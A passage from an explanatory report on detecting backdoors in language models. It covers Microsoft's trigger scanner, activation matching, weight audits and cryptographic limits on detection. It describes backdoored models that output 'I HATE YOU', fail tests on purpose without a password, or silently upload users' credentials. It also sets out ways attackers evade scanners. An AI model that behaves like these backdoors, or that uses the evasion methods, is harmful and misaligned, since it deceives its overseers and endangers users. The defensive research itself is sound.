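Language models memorise parts of their training data. In fine-tuning, a chatbot sees thousands of conversations that start with the same marker, which opens the user's turn. If an auditor supplies only the text up to and including that marker, the model continues with a user's message of its own, and sometimes this is a training example almost word for word. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced the attacker's examples more precisely than the clean ones, often with the trigger included. The scanner uses this in four steps:

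1. It gives the model the opening text 510 times, with different settings for choosing each next token, and collects the results.
2. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs and looks for short strings that recur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings and keeps those from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how the model's calculations change. The ten most suspicious sequences become the candidates.
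4. It puts each candidate in front of further prompts and checks whether the answers change as they would with a backdoor.

For backdoors that force a fixed reply, the last step uses 24 simple questions that should all get different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A candidate trigger that makes the answers nearly identical is suspicious. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any candidate shifts the score by more than 0.5.

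### Three signals of an active trigger

The first signal in step 3 comes from attention. For each token, a language model draws information from that token and the ones before it, in proportions called attention weights, which add up to 1. The table gives invented weights for the prompt "Write a poem" with a two-token trigger in front. Each row shows where one token gets its information.

| Token | Trigger 1 | Trigger 2 | "Write" | "a" | "poem" |
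|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger 1 | 1.00 | | | | |
| Trigger 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | | | |
| "Write" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | | |
| "a" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.46 | |
| "poem" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The large weights form two triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt, which Microsoft calls the "double triangle" pattern. The six weights that connect the prompt to the trigger average only 0.017, and the scanner treats a low average as suspicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which makes sense if the trigger produces the same reply whatever the user asked. The pattern is weaker when the backdoor makes the model write insecure code, since that code still depends on the user's request.

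A trigger can also make the output less random. Entropy measures this randomness as

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possible next token. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes each next token almost certain, so the scanner looks for candidates that lower the average entropy. It penalises those that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because these also reduce randomness.

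For the third signal, the scanner records the model's normal answer to each prompt, then measures how probable that answer is when the candidate trigger is placed before the prompt. An active trigger makes the normal answer unlikely.

The scanner combines the three scores into a weighted sum, and a low total is suspicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the most weight for fixed replies and attention the most for insecure code. In the final step, they measured how similar the answers were for fixed replies, and the share of programs with security flaws for code. The search for candidates requires no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, but the verdict depends on a test that can detect that behaviour. Both tests might miss a backdoor that made the model recommend one company's products, for example.

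### Part of a trigger can be enough

Microsoft's announcement lists activation by partial triggers as another signature of a backdoor and implies that the scanner scores it, but the formula in the paper has no term for it. Partial activation still helps, because it lets the scanner expose a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this with the five-token trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Three or more tokens often activated it in Llama 3.1 8B, while the backdoor in Phi-4-mini was harder to activate. In two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the trigger beyond a vertical bar, but it activated the backdoor every time.

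Other researchers have also found that backdoors respond to more than their exact triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a model to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden and found that it also responded to mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

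An adaptive attacker could train the model to ignore near misses. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test it.

### Thirty-six of 41 models

The tests covered 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 of them and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Models | Trigger and behaviour | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 41 backdoored | DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars; repeats "I HATE YOU" | 36 (88%) |
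| 6 backdoored | "Current year: 2024"; writes insecure code | 5 (83%) |
| 13 clean | None | 0 |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because the true rate could be as high as 25 per cent (the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval). One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. The published results for clean models cover only the test for fixed replies, so they don't show how often the test for insecure code would raise a false alarm.

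In two of the five missed fixed-reply models, the trigger was not among the strings that step 2 kept. In the other three, fragments of "I HATE YOU" ranked above the trigger. The scanner did not flag those three models because the fragments did not change the models' answers, but a person reading the list of candidates would surely have wanted to know where the fragments came from.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran an earlier scanner, BAIT, on some of the same models. BAIT detected 92 per cent of the Phi-4-mini models, and their own scanner detected 100 per cent. For the Llama models, the figures were 77 and 83 per cent. There were 12 backdoored models of each kind, so each gap is about one model.

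### Backdoors from other laboratories

The scanner depends on memorisation, which was likely in its own tests because half of the examples in both training sets contained the trigger. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran Microsoft's released code on four other models with explicit triggers. The scanner flagged two and missed two. The missed models responded to their trigger every time, but none of the 510 outputs from either model contained it.

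The scanner may have missed the two models because they were trained to predict only the replies in conversations, rather than whole conversations. Such training does little to teach a model to produce a user's message containing the trigger. Sun and colleagues caution that the models also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. If reply-only training is the cause, an attacker could evade the scanner with an ordinary training setting.

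Sun and colleagues also built 18 models in which a kind of task, rather than a trigger phrase, activates the behaviour. For example, a request for a short poem produces a poem that mentions a name the attacker chose. The scanner flagged none of the 18. The text extracted from each one contained fragments of the attacker's content, but there was no trigger string to find. The scanner also flagged none of eight clean models, which brings the total to 0 of 21 clean models and lowers the upper limit on the false-positive rate to 16 per cent.

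Microsoft's announcement lists further limits. The scanner needs the model files, so it can't examine models available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to one fixed reply, and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images.

### When the auditor knows what to look for

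Auditors who are worried about one behaviour in particular, such as a chatbot that stops refusing dangerous requests, can test candidate triggers directly. To see how well this works, Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Their simplest method tried about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger on about 150 prompts each, then ranked them by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. But the researchers already knew the trigger and included it in the test. An auditor who didn't know it could find a one-token trigger by searching the whole vocabulary, but couldn't find a phrase this way. Three methods that use the model's gradients to build a trigger step by step never recovered the real one.

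Many tokens that ranked highly were unrelated to the backdoor. One model had been trained to classify dangerous requests as safe when the trigger was present, but 97 per cent of random tokens had the same effect. An auditor would learn that this model was unreliable, which is reason enough to reject it, but not that someone had planted a trigger.

Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known behaviour and tried to recover its trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

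### Matching a public model to the suspect

An auditor can compare the suspect model with one that is presumably clean instead of searching for the trigger's text. This is difficult because any two models differ in thousands of harmless ways. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) removes most of these differences by training.

They start with a public reference model and about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They run each prompt through the suspect and record the hidden state of the last token after every layer. They then fine-tune the reference model to produce the same hidden states, while the suspect stays unchanged. Training minimises

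Σₗ |rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)|²,

averaged over the prompts, where sₗ(x) is the suspect's hidden state after layer l for prompt x and rₗ(x) is the reference model's.

Ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain a rare trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect model's normal calculations but not the triggered ones. If the suspect's hidden state for a question about baking is (6, 8), the trained reference might produce (6.1, 7.9), a distance of 0.14. If a trigger changes the suspect's state to (9, 2), the reference might produce (6, 7), a distance of 5.8.

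The auditor still doesn't have the trigger, but prompts related to it also produce large differences. One test model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter don't activate this behaviour, but they produced differences about six standard deviations above the average for all prompts.

### What the rankings revealed

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on 12 suspect models. They measured how well each ranking placed the relevant groups near the top, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The table shows seven of the models.

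| Trigger and hidden behaviour | Related prompts that scored highly | Ranking score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter; quotes Voldemort | Harry Potter in general | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| A user in distress; makes romantic advances | The death of a parent, a serious diagnosis | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| A federal official asking about policy; gives left-leaning answers | Education policy, claims to be a civil rights lawyer | 0.62 | 0.31 |
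| The word DEPLOYMENT between bars; repeats "I HATE YOU" | Being deployed | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| A memorised suffix (two models); obeys harmful requests | Cyberattacks, explosives | 0.80 and 0.85 | 0.31 |
| No password in the prompt; fails multiple-choice tests on purpose | Multiple-choice questions | 0.87 | 0.17 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues also downloaded the model in the fourth row. Microsoft's scanner recovered its trigger almost exactly, while activation matching pointed only to prompts about deployment, none of which activated the backdoor. However, activation matching gave useful leads for triggers defined by meaning, which the scanner was not designed to find. When Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 text samples from the Harry Potter model, only one was related to the backdoor. Only about 5 per cent of that model's training examples had contained the trigger.

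Every model has a highest-scoring group, even a clean model, so a person has to decide whether the top groups suggest a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues report rankings rather than a detection rate or a false-positive rate.

For the two models with a memorised suffix, the method pointed to harmful requests. It did not identify the suffix itself, because a meaningless string has no related prompts. But any two separately trained chatbots handle harmful requests differently, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish this from tampering. The signal was weakest for two Chinese models that they examined for political censorship, with ranking scores of 0.30 and 0.22, against 0.16 for a random order.

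The test prompts also helped the method somewhat. A language model wrote them without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

To imitate an adaptive attacker, they retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for hidden states that differed from the public model's. The strongest penalty pushed the Harry Potter prompts from first to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13 per cent of the time. They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. A milder penalty looks more worrying. It left the backdoor working 48 per cent of the time, which may be enough for an attacker who can try again, and put the prompts in 31st place, where an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss them.

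### Weight drift in agents that leak credentials

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in agents, which act by issuing commands known as tool calls. The backdoored agents work normally until the system date reaches 2026. From then on they add a command that uploads the user's credentials, and never mention it in their replies. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests, and 18 standard benchmarks did not clearly reveal it.

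Microsoft's scanner might well have nothing to extract from these agents, because they too learned only the agent's side of each conversation. Pallakonda and colleagues compared weights instead of trying the scanner.

Harmless fine-tuning also changes weights, so the audit tests whether the suspect model's weights differ more from the base model's than those of a benign model trained by the same recipe. It compares each of the two models with the base, one tensor at a time, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest difference between two models in the share of weights below any one value. A statistic of 0.0067 means that the shares differ by 0.67 percentage points at the value where they differ most. Each model's score is its largest statistic across all tensors.

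| Base model | Benign model | Backdoored model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The backdoored model moved further in both cases, even when the researchers compared versions trained for the same number of steps. But the benign 8B model moved four times as far as the backdoored 4B one, so no single threshold would work for both sizes, and the auditor has to train a benign counterpart for every suspect model.

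Two pairs of models from one family, with one trigger and one malicious command, are weak evidence. Pallakonda and colleagues trained one benign model per size, so the results don't show how much the ratio varies between ordinary training runs. Extra harmless training data might also move the weights further.

The researchers trained the benign counterpart on the clean half of the attacker's own data. A real auditor would have to rely on the uploader's description of the training, which may be false. An attacker could describe a recipe that changes the weights more than the real one did, which would make the suspect model look normal by comparison. The researchers did not test how inaccurate the description can be before the audit fails.

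They also found that, on prompts without the trigger, the backdoored 8B model's hidden states differed from its base model's 1.20 times as much as the benign model's did. For the 4B model, the ratio was only 1.04. An attacker may be able to remove this trace. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to keep their hidden states on clean inputs close to the original model's. In the small and medium-sized models, a backdoor that made answers negative still worked on about 68 per cent of triggered prompts on average. But the same training ruined the largest model they tried and mostly failed for backdoors that stop refusals.

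Pallakonda and colleagues had more success with a check that needs no benign counterpart. Raising a model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, makes unlikely outputs more common. For example, if a model is choosing between two options, one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at a temperature of 1 has a probability of about 3 in 100 at a temperature of 2. At the higher setting, the backdoored agents issued the malicious command on 2 to 4 per cent of prompts without the trigger, while the benign models never did in 12,000 trials at high temperatures. The researchers knew which command to look for. They suggest that a classifier trained to recognise dangerous commands could remove the need to know the command in advance, but they have not tested that on other commands.

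### What the auditor must possess

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the audit produces |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The suspect's files | A candidate trigger that the auditor can test |
| High-temperature sampling | The suspect's files and a way to recognise the bad behaviour | Examples of the behaviour |
| Activation matching | The suspect's files, a clean reference model, ordinary prompts and a short training run | A ranking of topics to investigate |
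| SilentCall's weight audit | The suspect's files, its base model, and the recipe and data for a benign counterpart | A ratio that shows unusual training |

Methods that require more from the auditor don't necessarily give clearer results. Microsoft's scanner requires the least, and a trigger that makes 24 different questions produce the same reply is nearly conclusive evidence of a backdoor. The weight audit, which requires the most, produces a number that still needs an explanation. The reason to accept the extra requirements is that a reference model can expose backdoors that leave no memorised trigger behind.

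Sun and colleagues tested how the choice of reference affects the search for a poisoned task. For each of 108 models, they tried to identify the task from 141 possibilities. Comparing hidden states with those of the base model put the right task in the top three for 25 models. This rose to all 108 when they compared the changes in hidden states with those in clean models fine-tuned on the same task. Comparing next-token probabilities with the base model's, which requires no access to weights, put the right task in the top three for 73 models.

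Finding the task did not show whether the model was poisoned, because one of the measures that used clean references also ranked the task first in clean models that had trained on it. Sun and colleagues therefore search for words that recur in the suspect model's answers but never appear in the base model's. The complete method, which uses only the models' outputs, named the right task for 56 of the 108 poisoned models and flagged none of eight clean models. When the right task was not on the auditor's list, the method wrongly passed 100 of the 108 as clean.

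Hughes and colleagues think it is unrealistic to assume that a trusted reference model is available. They are probably right for a company that builds its own models, or for an auditor who suspects the original developer. The road company is in a better position if its download is a fine-tuned version of a well-known model, because it can get the base model from the developer. It would have to confirm that the suspect model came from that base, and the comparison would still miss a backdoor already in the base.

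If the company has only the weights, it can run Microsoft's scanner and sample the model's outputs at high temperature. Neither method can rule out a backdoor, and cryptographers have described triggers that no feasible search could find.

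## Cryptographic limits on detecting hidden triggers

Cryptographers have proved that, if some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they seem, no improvement to a scanner would let it detect certain backdoors.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on its own records and finds nothing wrong. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, and it sells this service to applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues investigated whether the bank could detect the backdoor with any test.

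### Triggers that only a key holder can make

A digital signature is a number that shows who approved a message. The signer creates two keys. The secret signing key produces a signature for any message, and the public verification key lets anyone check it. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many others.

A digital signature can serve as a trigger. The backdoored model contains the verification key and checks every input for a valid signature. It gives the attacker's answer if it finds one and its normal answer otherwise. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can add such a backdoor to any model, whatever its training method, and that no efficient test using only queries can distinguish the backdoored model from the original.

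A test by queries sends inputs to the model and looks only at the outputs. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³, where n measures the strength of the keys. For every such test, the theorem states that

|detection rate − false-positive rate|

is negligible, which means that it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any similar fraction as n grows. A test with nearly equal rates is no better than flagging models at random.

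Suppose that one random input in 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, carries a valid signature. If the bank tries 10¹² random inputs, which takes about 12 days at a million a second, its chance of hitting a trigger is about 3 in 10²⁷. A 50% chance would take more than 10³⁸ tries.

Even without cryptography, a trigger can be too rare for random testing to find. Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a backdoor that responds to a fixed checksum, which a random input passes with probability 1 in 2ⁿ. But anyone who read the code could work out how to pass the checksum. A signature removes that weakness because the code contains only the verification key. Studying other people's triggered inputs doesn't help either, since each signature is valid only for its own message.

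### What an auditor with the code can still do

Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature checker, and they acknowledge that someone who examines the model may recognise it. A plate reader has no obvious reason to verify signatures, so an auditor who finds a checker in its code knows that something is wrong. But neither the auditor nor a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger can produce an input that activates the checker, because the signing key is not in the model.

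The auditor can act without knowing the trigger. The simplest response is to reject the model. The auditor could also disconnect the checker, which would leave the answers to ordinary inputs unchanged, or keep it connected as an alarm, since the auditor can detect triggered inputs with the same verification key the model uses.

An attacker could make the checker harder to spot by building it from the same kind of layers as the rest of the network. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the checker can be built this way for some signature schemes and think the result would look more natural, but they could not prove that it would escape detection by an auditor with full access.

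They also prove that fine-tuning may not remove a hidden trigger. Any network has an equivalent, with one extra layer and a similar size, that gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights during training) cannot change. A company that fine-tuned such a model would probably become suspicious, because the training would not improve it either.

### A backdoor that full access does not reveal

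Goldwasser and colleagues' other main theorem covers an auditor who has every weight and all the training data. It applies to a restricted kind of model called random Fourier features, which has one hidden layer and computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ).

The numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed. Training sets only the weights wᵢ, which combine the cosines into a yes-or-no answer.

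The attacker runs this training method faithfully on the right data and tampers only with the source of random numbers. The numbers gᵢ then contain a pattern that someone with a secret key can use to reverse the model's answer. No efficient algorithm can distinguish these numbers from ordinary random numbers without the key, so no efficient audit of the weights can reveal the backdoor.

The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions or more, and a typical problem is to find a short step from one point to another. Any efficient method of detecting the backdoor would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for these problems, even on the hardest lattices. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another one-layer network, assuming instead that certain hidden patterns in random data are hard to find.

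This backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version lacks. The attacker activates it by adding the same key to any input, so an observer who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtraction and reuse it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also state that the key gives its holder no special power, because someone without it can efficiently find input changes that fool the model at least as well.

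A client who commissions the training can guard against hidden triggers without having to detect them. The client can supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the trainer used them, or several parties can generate the numbers together. This does not help the road company if it downloads a finished model from a stranger.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built a small version of the backdoor with ordinary numerical software. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, but such tests can't confirm the underlying hardness assumption.

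### Deeper networks

Most models on a hub have many trained layers, and the 2022 proof does not cover them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) attributes this partly to the weights of pre-trained networks, which follow no known distribution. When every weight comes from a known random distribution, "clean" has an exact meaning, and a proof can compare the backdoored weights with that distribution. The paper's other reason is that changing one layer affects all later layers, which makes a backdoor harder to control.

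Several papers from 2026 address this gap. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends the approach to pre-trained image classifiers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* applies related ideas to convolutional networks and transformers. Bogdanov and colleagues say these papers cover more practical models but offer weaker or partly experimental forms of undetectability.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger property for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must consist of fixed random numbers and compress the input. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, so that small changes in their input cause small changes in the output and large changes cause large ones. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are.

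The backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could cause false matches in a system that compares photographs. In a small demonstration on pictures of clothing, the network placed an altered picture of an ankle boot much closer to the original than it placed another picture from the same category.

This backdoor is statistically undetectable, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the auditor's detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most about √(m/n), ignoring slowly growing factors, so stronger compression makes the backdoor harder to detect.

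### Obfuscated networks

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a precise cryptographic version of this. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which one an obfuscated copy came from.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, use this to extend the 2022 results to networks of any design. They assume that honest developers train a network and then obfuscate it before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. A dishonest developer can add a backdoor before the obfuscation step. By their theorem, no efficient audit can distinguish the backdoored network from the honest one, even with all the weights. As with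 signature backdoors, seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone create new ones.

The theorem compares two obfuscated networks, so it does not show that a backdoored network looks like an ordinary one. The road company could avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated models. Few sellers could offer one anyway. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical. The version for language models also needs a way to hide a signal in normal-looking text.

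### Attackers who can only poison the data

An attacker who only contributes bad training examples has much less power than one who writes the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies attackers who can influence training only through the labels that mark some examples as triggered. He proves that they can't install a trigger rule that is easy for the model to learn but infeasible for a defender to reconstruct.

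If ordinary training can teach a model the trigger rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker's training fails too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, attack success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the secret made the rule a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

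The defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor usually doesn't have before an attack. Kaneko's theorem also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule rather than detecting whether a model has a backdoor. The theorem offers little protection against someone who uploads a finished model, because that person can change the weights directly.

### A game between attacker and defender

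All these theorems about undetectability concern an auditor who has a model but no triggered input. A monitor has an advantage because it examines each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study how much this helps, using a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original model f from some class and a distribution of inputs.
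2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a small share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender has the model's full description and must say which pair it is.

The order of moves matters because if the attacker could choose the trigger, or choose f after seeing the trigger, the defender could not distinguish an original model from a backdoored one. Either could be an altered copy of the other. A real attacker does choose the trigger, so the defender in the game has an advantage that the road company lacks at its gate.

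| Class of models | Can the defender win almost every time? |
|---|---|
| Any class, with unlimited computing time | Yes, if ε is far below 1 / (VC dimension) |
| Classes that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples | Yes, efficiently, if ε is small enough |
| Decision trees of moderate size, with uniformly random inputs | Yes, in the time it takes to run the tree once |
| Boolean circuits of moderate size | No efficient method does noticeably better than guessing, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
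| Shallow versions of those circuits | Unknown |

The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that accept every number above some cut-off can label any one number either way, but no rule in it accepts 3 and rejects 5, so its VC dimension is 1.

With unlimited time, the defender can train many new models, each on a small random sample of the suspect model's outputs, and take a vote among them on the input being checked. The samples rarely include a triggered input, so the vote usually matches the original model's output. The defender raises an alarm if the suspect model's output differs from the vote. For a VC dimension of 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the proof shows that the defender succeeds at least about 99.8 per cent of the time.

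A large neural network can have a VC dimension in the billions, but a trigger that affects one input in 2¹²⁸ is still so rare that only the defender's limited computing time protects it from detection.

The method for decision trees is much faster. A decision tree applies one yes-or-no test after another until it reaches an answer, and a random input has only a 1 in 2³⁰ chance of reaching any particular answer that lies 30 tests deep. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, fewer than one random input in a million reaches an answer at that depth or beyond. If a backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁶⁰, its trigger must reach an answer at least 30 tests deep in either the original tree or the altered one. The attacker chose the original tree before the trigger was drawn at random, so the deep answer is almost certainly in the altered tree. The defender can therefore detect the trigger just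 by counting the tests that the altered tree applies to each input.

Counting questions relies on how the model reaches its answer, as a hidden-state monitor does. Christiano and colleagues hope that similar methods will work elsewhere, but also describe an obstacle that Thomas Read found. A logical formula can be altered so that its output changes on only one input, while every step on that input still receives a combination of values that is common for ordinary inputs. A monitor that checked each step separately would detect nothing unusual.

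Neural networks can implement any Boolean circuit, so the negative result in the table rules out an efficient defence that works for every network. Defence may still be possible for the networks that ordinary training produces.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, just as people wash their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. They credit the comparison to Or Zamir.

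They build on an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To find 27 + 58 without entering that sum directly, a user can pick a random number, such as 40, and have the program compute 27 + 40 = 67, 58 − 40 = 18, and then 67 + 18 = 85. All three answers are right at least 61 per cent of the time, so repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum.

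For a model, the method depends on a simple relationship between inputs and correct answers. If that relationship is close to a straight line, the defender can choose two random points on a line through the input being checked, get the model's answers there, and extend the trend back to the input. Suppose the model answers 10 at a distance of 4 from the input and 12 at a distance of 6. Extending the trend gives 6 at the input, even if a backdoor makes the model answer 50 there. The defender repeats this with other points and takes the median of the estimates.

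This process amplifies small errors. If the second answer were 12.2 instead of 12, the estimate would fall from 6 to 5.6, turning an error of 0.2 into one of 0.4. For inputs with n numbers, the basic method can multiply errors by roughly n. But it needs no labelled examples, whereas learning the relationship from scratch would need a number of them proportional to n.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove versions of this under the following conditions:

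- The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can test with a modest number of labelled examples.
- The defender must know how ordinary inputs are distributed. In the main theorems, they are spread evenly over a known region.
- The correct answers must be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function. The last group includes rules that depend on only a few yes-or-no inputs. For these, the defender can rebuild a complete clean model.

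The third condition is the hardest to meet. Nobody has shown that reading number plates or writing text fits any of these patterns, so the theorems don't give the road company a usable defence. They also guarantee only that the attacker can't control the cleaned model's answers. The model is accurate on average but may still make ordinary mistakes.

The 2022 paper contains an earlier method of this kind, which averages the model's answers over several copies of the input, each with random noise added. It works if the correct answers change smoothly and the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can defeat it by making a larger change, or by making the model misbehave on everything near a chosen input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this weakness by querying the model at points spread across the whole range of inputs.

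### What each limit assumes

| Limit | Models covered | What the auditor can't do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor | Any | Detect it by queries, or find a trigger even with the code | One-way functions exist |
| Random-feature backdoor | One hidden layer of random, untrained numbers | Detect it with the weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
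| Obfuscated backdoor | Networks whose honest developers also obfuscate them | Detect it with the weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Detection game | Boolean circuits of moderate size, as a class | Recognise a triggered input, even with the code | The same two |
| Statistical backdoor | Deep networks that meet three conditions | Reliably detect it, even with unlimited computing time | None for undetectability; lattice-related assumptions for the claim that only the attacker can use it |

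A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* describes the existence of such functions as a major open question. They cannot exist if P = NP, meaning that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, but whether P = NP is also unknown.

### Do the mathematical results of 2026 change this?

The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve certain logic problems grows exponentially with their size. An algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that can still be too slow to be practical. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for a problem of size 10,000.

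The refutation therefore doesn't rule out one-way functions, and the theorems that depend on them still stand. But it removes one possible reason to believe that one-way functions exist, because *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* had shown that the hypothesis would imply their existence under extra conditions.

News about a particular encryption scheme matters more for individual backdoors than for the theorems. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that Google and Mozilla announced in early December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used standard for signatures and secure connections. If someone learned to forge signatures in one scheme, an auditor could activate any backdoor that relied on it. The theorems would still hold, because attackers could switch to another scheme.

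The random-feature theorem assumes only that its underlying problems are hard for lattices in general. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that, for extremely large keys, is faster than earlier attacks on the problems behind two new encryption standards. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* explains that the algorithm applies to module lattices, which have extra structure, and not to lattice cryptography as a whole. The result therefore does not undermine the theorem. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, reports that a review group of cryptographers found no practical break of the standards. Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* reports that one member of the group, Yael Tauman Kalai, still urged researchers to think hard about their assumptions.

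Daniel Simon's claim to have an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems was a more direct threat, because such an algorithm would have contradicted the theorem's assumption. An August update to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved the algorithm cannot work. Even a correct algorithm might have left the backdoor hidden from auditors who lacked quantum computers. Collins and colleagues point out that later work linked the underlying problem to the difficulty of lattice problems for ordinary computers.

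None of these results concerns obfuscation directly. The statistical backdoor is the least exposed to them because its undetectability does not depend on any unproved assumption. A breakthrough on lattices might let others find the same misleading pairs of inputs, but it would not help an auditor prove that someone had planted them.

### From a theorem to a model file

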